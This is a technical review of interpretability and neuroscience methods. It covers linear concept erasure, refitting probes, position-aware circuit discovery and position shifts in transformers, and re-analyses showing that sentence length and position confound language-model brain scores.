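In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) remove a property from hidden states by making every entry's covariance with the property zero. For a property with separate classes, such as part of speech, this is the same as giving all classes the same mean hidden state. They prove that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the hidden state, for any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression.

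Of the many projections that satisfy the condition, LEACE changes the hidden states least on average. It first rescales the hidden states so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It then deletes the directions that correlate with the property and reverses the rescaling.

For a single number such as token count *n*, the formula reduces to

*h*′ = *h* − *c*(*n̂* − *n̄*) / Var(*n̂*)

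where *c* lists the covariance of each entry with *n*, *n̂* is the best linear prediction of *n* from the hidden state, and *n̄* is the average count. The subtracted term has covariance *c* with *n*, so nothing is left over. Residualization subtracts *c*(*n* − *n̄*)/Var(*n*) instead, using the true count. If the linear prediction explains half the variance in *n*, LEACE changes the hidden states twice as much, measured by mean squared distance.

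Residualization is therefore the less destructive way to control a probe for length. LEACE is better for testing whether the model uses its own estimate of length, because it removes that estimate, including its errors. Either method also works for log frequency if the researcher replaces *n* with the log frequency of the token at the read position. As with regression, the researcher should fit the eraser on training prompts only.

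For a continuous property, the guarantee covers only least-squares regression. Curved effects can remain, but a researcher can reduce them by dividing token counts into ten bins and erasing the bins as classes. This deletes at most nine directions.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the erased variable is divided into classes, equal class means do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose that after erasure every short prompt scores 0, while 90% of long prompts score −1 and the other 10% score 9. Both groups average 0, but the short prompt scores higher in 90% of short-long pairs, so the score detects short prompts with an AUROC of 0.9.

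Non-linear information also remains. For example, under uniform attention, the variance of an attention output falls with position while its mean can stay at zero. There is then no covariance for LEACE to remove, but a small neural network could still estimate the position from the size of the entries. Token frequency is equally hard to remove completely if individual words remain recognizable.

Later layers can also recompute position after it is removed. Ruscio and colleagues deleted the direction that best predicted position at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, and the effect of absolute position on attention scores fell by only 3%, compared with 17% when they switched off 52 random attention heads. The causal mask still limits how many tokens each head can attend to, so every later attention block has access to position. In GPT-2, attention heads copy position information from one token to another.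 *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that 61% to 67% of the variance in these heads' output is a linear function of the model's position embeddings. If position information were erased only at the token where activations are read, these heads could still copy it back from other tokens.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that deleting the direction of a probe's weights, *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w* with *w* scaled to length one, doesn't remove the information the probe detects. Researchers commonly delete this direction and then measure how much worse the model performs. They take a large drop as evidence that the model depends on the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Neither conclusion follows, because the information is still there.

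The experiments used small four-layer networks of five types: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs. Each type learned three tasks from sequences of 40 symbols. The tasks were to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), how a series of swaps and rotations has reordered three objects, and how deeply the current bracket is nested. Training each type on each task with four seeds gave 60 networks.

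Jiang deleted the probe's direction from the hidden states, then trained a new probe on the altered states. Probe accuracy stayed at 1.000 for the transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for a Mamba network on parity. In 58 of the 60 networks, accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

For example, if a hidden state contains the same label twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*), a probe may use only the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can use the second. The model's performance collapses if it was using the first entry, even though the label is still available, and doesn't change if it was using the second. LEACE would remove both copies by deleting the direction (1, 1), along which the class means differ.

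Jiang instead deleted probe directions one at a time, refitting the probe after each deletion, until no linear probe beat chance or the budget ran out. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the transformers, including Pythia-160M, which Jiang fine-tuned on two of the tasks. Lost accuracy is the share of the model's advantage over chance that disappeared after the deletions.

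| Task | Model | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Four-layer transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.66 (0.50) | 95% | 0% |
| Reordering | Four-layer transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.19 (0.17) | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets | Four-layer transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.31 (0.09) | 93% | 59% |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.54 (0.50) | 71% | 2% |
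| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 of 768 | 0.42 (0.09) | 92% | 42% |

On parity and reordering, deleting a single direction reduced the small networks' performance by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that they hardly used the information. However, an appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity networks, so the contrast may be smaller than the 4.9% figure suggests. The bracket results are less clear because deleting the same number of random directions also does serious damage. When Jiang deleted only 32 directions from the small transformer, performance fell by 83% for probe directions and 4% for random ones.

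LEACE might avoid this problem, since it removes at most one direction for parity and ten for the eleven bracket depths. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Repeatedly deleting probe directions removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance.

In one of Jiang's Mamba networks, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy on parity to chance, but the network still solved the task. It may have kept the information in a non-linear form or recomputed it later. Successful erasure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model can solve the task without the information.

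The choice of layer matters too. In Pythia-160M, the probe for brackets was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. The probe and the deletion also have to use the same hidden state. Some software records the last state after a final normalization, while the deletion happens before it.

For token count, the refitting test trains new probes to predict the count from the erased hidden states of held-out prompts. It makes sense to try both a linear probe and a small neural network, and to repeat the test at later layers if the erasure was applied while the model ran. If the new probes can still predict the count, a probe for errors may still be using it.

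### Circuits for prompts of different lengths

Methods for finding circuits usually score each connection by estimating the effect of replacing its activation with the one from a different prompt, then summing over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this sum. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a connection that scores +100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of only 5. Many small scores can also outweigh a large one. A connection that scores 2 at every position ranks above one that scores 100 at only one position in a 60-token prompt, but below it in a 20-token prompt.

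These problems changed which connections ranked highest in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% changed when positive and negative scores could cancel, compared with 3.9% between different samples of prompts. For the second problem, 17.5% changed, compared with 3.6% between samples.

Their method scores each connection separately at each position, including attention connections between positions. This works directly if all prompts have the same layout, like the 21-token prompts in the study of rare and common words. When the layouts differ, they divide each prompt into spans that have matching roles across prompts. For example, the subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and might be "Black Plague" in another prompt. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages these sums over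 prompts. A language model can define the spans and label the prompts.

Haklay and colleagues tested three tasks in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 to evaluate it. Position-aware circuits reproduced the full model's predictions with far fewer connections than ordinary circuits, and with orders of magnitude fewer in a task about years. Part of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit that includes a connection must include it at every position.

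Spans match tokens by role, which is often more useful than matching them by position. But token position still varies, since the same role can come later in a longer prompt. Summing scores within a span also makes the total depend on the number of tokens, and "Black Plague" has more tokens than "war". All prompts must contain the same spans in the same order, which rules out most collections of ordinary user requests.

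### Shifting positions while the text stays the same

A model's position encoding uses an index for each token, normally counting up from 0. A researcher can start the count at 256 instead, without adding any text. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 33 public models on 3,000 short problems, such as copying words and adding numbers.

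The twelve models with a learned vector for each position lost 13 to 52 percentage points of accuracy. The other 21 use rotary encoding or ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Across all the shifts that preserved the distances between tokens, only 40 of these models' 948,000 answers changed at full numerical precision. Leaving a gap of 64 in the position numbering partway through the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 44 points and affected models with all three kinds of encoding.

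*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that GPT-2's most likely next token stayed the same under moderate shifts. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that shifts changed between 14% and 87% of the top predictions in four models with learned positions, including two versions of GPT-2. The results may differ because the first study's main experiments used short sentences such as "The capital of France is", where one answer is much more likely than the rest.

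Activations in rotary models depend on position because the number of earlier tokens affects attention through the causal mask. Shifting every index doesn't change that number, so a researcher has to add text to vary it, for example with fillers of different lengths.

Shifts can also happen by accident. To process several prompts at once, software often pads the shorter ones on the left with meaningless tokens, which it hides from the model. If the position indices count this padding, a 60-token prompt in a batch padded to 600 tokens starts at index 540. Shorter prompts shift more, so padding creates a length confound in models with learned positions. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found that changing the padding altered about one in five predictions of their GPT-2-type classifiers. Numbering only the real tokens removed the effect. In the same test, no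 predictions changed for Qwen3, a rotary model.

Unmasked padding, which the model attends to like any other token, is a poor substitute for filler text. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 unmasked padding tokens before prompts in ten models. Hidden states changed most in the Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models. With 16 padding tokens, Llama 2 7B answered "Are you a human?" with gibberish. Training software normally masks padding, so these changes may come from the unfamiliar tokens rather than from position.

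### States the model never meets

| Intervention | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting position means | Whether a result depends on the average effect of position | Effects that differ between texts |
| Linear erasure | Whether a probe or the later layers need linear information about length or frequency | Non-linear information, and position that later layers compute again |
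| Shifting all indices | Whether the model depends on the index itself | The effect of the number of earlier tokens |
| Adding filler | The total effect of a longer prompt | Effects of the filler's content |

Changing recorded activations after a run cannot affect the model's computation. Changing activations during a run can produce hidden states that never occur with real text, and the model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the removed information. Shifting position indices can cause the same problem. In GPT-2's training, a token at index 256 always had 256 tokens before it, but if a prompt is shifted to start at index 256, its first token has none.

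Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer, fitting each layer's eraser after applying those for earlier layers. The table shows average surprisal in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older erasure method that ignores correlations between hidden-state entries.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.69 | 0.62 |
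| Random directions erased | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech erased with LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech erased with SAL | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Prediction from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The random control suggests that both models rely on part of speech. But after LEACE, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a table of token frequencies would. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict common words, so some of the damage probably comes from unfamiliar hidden states. The gap between LEACE and SAL also shows how much a property's estimated importance depends on the method.

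Deleting random directions is a weak control if they contain less variance than the directions being studied. Jiang therefore also tested random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's, and deleting any one of them lowered accuracy by at most 0.4%. For length, a comparable control would erase a property that varies as much as length but should not matter for the task.

An intervention can increase the effect it is meant to remove. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues turned off the causal mask to isolate the position information in the hidden states. With the mask off, replacing the first token's starting vector reduced the effect of position on early attention scores by 40%. But when they replaced that token's hidden state at every layer with an average from the middle of the same prompt, the effect rose by 28%. The first token's state is normally identical in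 every prompt, and the replacement made it vary between prompts.

Replacing a value with a realistic one is usually safer than deleting it. For example, a researcher can replace pos*ₜ* with the mean for another position, much as the line-break study replaced one character count with another. The new hidden state then has a position component like those the model has processed before. But the other tokens keep their original positions, so the swap should either cover every token or change the position only slightly.

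## Re-analyses of language model and brain comparisons

The best-documented case in which position and length controls changed a published conclusion comes from neuroscience. Researchers record brain activity while volunteers read or listen to a text, and run the same text through a language model. They fit a linear regression that predicts the recordings from the model's hidden states. The brain score measures how well this regression predicts recordings left out of the fit.

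The regression is in effect a probe that predicts brain responses, so a sentence's length and position in the text can confound the score.

### Brain scores and untrained models

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) computed brain scores for 43 models on three existing datasets. Two of the datasets use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels.

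| Dataset | Participants | Text | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | 9 and 6, in two experiments | 168 short passages with 627 sentences, read | fMRI, one value per sentence |
| Fedorenko | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read | Electrodes on the brain, one value per word |
| Blank | 5 | 8 stories, heard | fMRI, one image every two seconds |

GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, did best. In one dataset it explained all the variance that wasn't due to noise in the recordings. Models that predicted the next word better also had higher brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

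Networks with random weights also scored well in the study by Schrimpf and colleagues. Training raised the scores by only about 50% on average, according to *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues, 2022). Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture itself may make a model's computations more like the brain's.

### Shuffled and contiguous splits

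Feghhi and colleagues re-analyzed the three datasets, starting with the earlier study's split into training and test data. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the samples, so the first and third sentences of a passage could be in the training data and the second in the test data. Brain responses to neighboring sentences are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as how alert the reader is. A shuffled split therefore raises the score of any model that gives neighboring sentences similar hidden states.

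A weak resemblance is enough. Feghhi and colleagues define the score as

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always predicting the training mean)

If the responses to any two sentences of a four-sentence passage have a correlation of only 0.1, the best prediction of one response from the other three has an *R*² of 0.025. With a proper split, the trained GPT2-XL reached an *R*² of only 0.032 and 0.037 in the two Pereira experiments.

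To measure the problem, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no linguistic information. It gives each passage its own features, which are zero for every other passage, and smooths them so that neighboring sentences get similar values. With shuffled splits, this autocorrelation model predicted the Pereira data better than GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first Pereira experiment, 63% in the second, and 57% in the electrode data. In the story data, its *R*² was about 104 times that of GPT2-XL.

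Contiguous splits keep each passage, sentence or story entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The autocorrelation model then scores zero, because its features for a test passage were zero throughout training. GPT2-XL still predicted the Pereira data, but its middle layers now scored highest, whereas its early and late layers had scored highest with shuffled splits. Across layers, shuffled and contiguous scores correlated at −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments. On the story data, GPT2-XL no longer beat chance.

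Some of the autocorrelation model's success may come from language, since sentences in one passage share a topic. But shuffled splits can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the reader's general state.

### Length and position in a random network

Using contiguous splits, Feghhi and colleagues tested whether the untrained GPT2-XL's predictions of brain recordings could be explained by two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage, from first to fourth. In both Pereira experiments, these features together predicted the recordings better than any combination that included the untrained network. They accounted for 98.4% of what the network explained in the first experiment and 100% in the second. Adding the network to these features improved the prediction significantly in fewer than 2% of voxels, below the 5% expected by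 chance, and in none after correction for multiple tests.

The random network encodes sentence length and position because the researchers summed its hidden states over each sentence. The sum grows with sentence length, and GPT-2's position vectors, even when random, give similar sums for sentences at the same place in different passages.

In the first experiment, the input layer scored best in six of ten random networks. That layer comes before any attention or feed-forward block, so these networks' best scores can't be evidence that those blocks compute anything brain-like.

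Pasquiou and colleagues used fMRI from 51 people who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*, and kept each ten-minute scanner run together when splitting the data. They found another reason why untrained models beat chance, which is that the models give identical words similar vectors, and people's brains also respond similarly to the same word. Assigning a fixed random vector to each word worked as well as an untrained recurrent network, with an average correlation of about 0.063, and slightly better than untrained transformers. Adding layers to an untrained GPT-2 lowered its score.

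### How to read the shares

For the trained GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues added features in order of complexity. These included static word vectors, which ignore context, and sense vectors, which distinguish, for example, a computer mouse from the animal. To represent sentence structure, they averaged GPT2-XL's own hidden states over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. The table shows how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance each set of features accounts for.

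| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| … plus static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| … plus word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| … plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The last row is less surprising than it looks because the structure feature comes from GPT2-XL itself, a problem the second row doesn't have. With GloVe vectors, which don't need a transformer, the shares were 82% and 87%.

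Each share comes from three regressions:

share = 1 − [*R*²(features and GPT2-XL) − *R*²(features)] / *R*²(GPT2-XL)

For length and position in the first experiment, the average scores give 1 − (0.0340 − 0.0147)/0.0315, or 39%. The difference in brackets is how much GPT2-XL adds to the score of the simple features.

The same averages also show how much the simple features add to the variance explained by GPT2-XL. Splitting the explained variance this way is called variance partitioning. The numbers below are percentages of the total variance in the brain responses.

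| Experiment and simple features | Only GPT2-XL | Both | Only simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, length and position | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| First, with word vectors | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Second, length and position | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Second, with word vectors | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The reported shares are the middle column divided by GPT2-XL's total. They differ slightly from what these averages give because Feghhi and colleagues calculated a share for each participant first. The overlap is 1.2% of the variance in these recordings, so 39% does not mean that length and position drive 39% of brain activity.

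The formula assigns all the shared variance to the simple features, so the shares don't prove that GPT2-XL predicts the overlapping part through length and position. The shared variance could also be assigned to GPT2-XL, and the dispute over surprisal and word frequency involves the same choice. Under that assignment, length and position add only 0.3% in the first experiment. The untrained network is a much clearer case, because it adds almost nothing to the simple features and has not been trained on any language.

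Position may also be a mediator. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained GPT2-XL explained. But the researchers who collected these recordings had found that activity rises from word to word, and linked the rise to readers building up the sentence's meaning. If so, controlling for position removes some of the signal from that process. Every sentence in this dataset has eight words, so position and accumulated meaning are hard to tell apart.

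### The same tests on 45 models

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) extended the re-analysis to 45 models, 36 of them from the original study. This time they combined position with word rate, the number of words per recorded sample, and applied these features to all three datasets.

Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what the untrained GPT2-XL explained in every dataset. For the trained model, position, word rate and static word vectors accounted for over 85% in the Pereira data. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% in the electrode data and nearly 100% in the stories. The figure for the stories means little, because GPT2-XL explains almost nothing there and the formula for these shares divides by that amount. The published formula also has a minimum where the text calls for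 a maximum, so taken literally it can never give a share below 100%.

The correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction performance was also no longer significant in any dataset among the 34 models that use context. With contiguous splits and the best pooling method for each model, it was significant only when the comparison included static word vectors, which are poor at both tasks. This doesn't rule out a link, because a test with 34 models misses a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time.

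The choice of pooling method changed the ranking of models even with contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues compared each left-to-right transformer with each bidirectional one on the Pereira data. The left-to-right model was significantly better in 51% of pairs with the last token's hidden state, which is always at a period, but in fewer than 10% with mean or sum pooling. Schrimpf and colleagues had used the last token and concluded that left-to-right models were the most brain-like.

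Some of the new null results come from very few participants. The electrode data come from five, and the one-sided test that Hadidi and colleagues used can reach *p* = 0.03 only if GPT2-XL does better in all five. GPT2-XL's failure to beat a position model in these data therefore does not show that the two perform equally well. In the Pereira data, which come from ten participants, GPT2-XL did beat the combination of position, word rate and word vectors with two of the three pooling methods.

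### Evidence from larger datasets

In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) agreed that shuffled splits had undermined the original results but warned against rejecting the whole field. A spot check suggested that most published studies had used contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues later reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one.

Another concern in the review is the choice of voxels. Schrimpf and colleagues kept voxels that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. These voxels may respond strongly to every sentence, which would leave little variation for a language model to explain and could favor simple features. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and restrict their conclusions to the three datasets.

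Nastase supports the link with next-word prediction by citing a study with about 100 participants each for fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Antonello and Huth (2024) also found the link, in people who had each listened to five hours of stories, but they dispute what it means. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, they suggest that learning to predict words may simply give a model features that are useful for many purposes, including describing brain responses. Pasquiou and colleagues trained their own models on the same texts and found that next-word prediction was a poor guide to brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues describe the evidence outside the three datasets as mixed but leaning positive.

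*Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2021) provides the strongest evidence that brain scores can reflect more than length. The researchers used unshuffled fMRI data from 345 people who listened to 27 stories. To isolate syntax, they wrote ten artificial sentences with the same grammar as each original sentence and averaged GPT-2's activations over them. Before interpreting the scores, they subtracted what word rate and speech sounds could predict.

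They then replaced the stories' sentences with random Wikipedia sentences of the same lengths. This control keeps sentence lengths and word positions the same, but it had lower brain scores than the syntactic activations. Random words and the original words in scrambled order also scored lower. Sentence length and position therefore can't explain the whole score in this dataset. Vocabulary is also a less likely explanation for the syntactic result, because the frequency of content words could not be decoded from the averaged activations.

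This seems to conflict with the Pereira data, where position and word rate accounted for over 80% of what a similar measure of syntax explained. Differences between the texts may explain this. The Pereira passages are only three or four sentences long, and in one experiment they tend to present information in the same order, so a sentence's position predicts much of its content. Stories lasting up to 56 minutes are much less regular.

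Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, re-analyzed the second Pereira experiment with 19 language models. Setting the models' position encodings to zero lowered brain scores by up to 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the highest score the noise allows. Parra takes this as evidence that the models need information about sentence structure to match the brain. But we would also expect this drop if the scores depended on position itself. Also, a model trained with position encodings may, without them, produce hidden states unlike those it produced in training, as in the interventions described in the previous section.

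Parra's second control used three models with a similar architecture, trained on protein data instead of text. Their brain scores vanished, which seems to count against the idea that position and length are enough. However, the random GPT2-XL encoded sentence length mainly because Feghhi and colleagues summed over tokens. For the protein models, Parra used one special token, which need not encode length in the same way. Parra also does not say whether the five 80/20 splits kept sentences from the same passage together. If they did not, a language model could score well by recognizing that two sentences share a topic, which a protein model cannot do. Repeating the protein comparison with sum pooling and whole passages held out would resolve much of this uncertainty.

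### Stricter controls

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that prediction scores alone are not enough to show alignment. Jia requires a model's features to predict held-out recordings better than both simple nuisance features and the best of eight severe controls, which include random features with the same autocorrelation and the model's own features shifted in time. The model must also reproduce patterns that recur between brains, lose accuracy selectively when a particular kind of information is removed, and come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings.

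None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of these requirements. Without the severe controls, 196 of 414 prediction results would have counted as improvements over the nuisance features. Jia also checked that the procedure can give a positive result. An artificial signal passed all the requirements. Patterns from one recording session passed the comparison with patterns from another in one of two datasets.

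The negative result is hard to generalize, though. The model features had a positive correlation with held-out recordings in only 35 of the 414 results, while noise should produce a positive correlation about half the time, so the procedure apparently extracted very little from the language models. In addition, 378 of the 414 results came from a single MEG dataset.

Requiring a layer to beat the best of eight controls is also a strict test, because the highest of eight noisy scores usually overestimates how well that control predicts the brain. One control swaps the labels of a model's layers, so a layer can fail against it simply because another layer of the same model predicts the brain equally well. Jia limits the conclusion to these data and features, not to language models in general, which seems right.

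### A length cue in brain decoding

The same confound appears when researchers try to recover language from brain recordings. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fed MEG recordings of whole sentences into a system, based on the speech recognizer Whisper, that chose the next token. Then they replaced the recordings with random noise of the same duration.

| Input | Variable length | Fixed length |
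|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 90.6% | 5.10% |
| Random noise | 66.3% | 1.53% |
| Chance | 0.8% | 0.05% |

The system pads short recordings, so its input contains information about how long each recording lasted. Duration helps to identify the sentence, and the sentence determines the tokens. Fixed-length inputs remove this cue, and accuracy drops by more than half. Noise still scores about 30 times chance, perhaps because a system can guess common tokens without using the recording. The 5.10% accuracy should therefore be compared with the 1.53% for noise, not with the 0.05% expected by chance.

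A better-controlled task shows that the recordings do contain information about speech. Zhang and colleagues cut them into three-second windows and trained a network to pick the matching audio from 1,464 candidates. They put all recordings of the same audio in the same split, so the network was never tested on audio it had trained on. It was correct 44% of the time, compared with 0.07% by chance.

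Combining the evidence from all the windows of a sentence raised accuracy to 52%. This step needed its own length control. Fixing the window length had removed the length cue from each recording, but longer sentences have more candidate windows, so pooling gave them more evidence and brought the cue back. When Zhang and colleagues left out the correction for the number of candidates, accuracy rose to 71%, and the inflation was larger for longer sentences.
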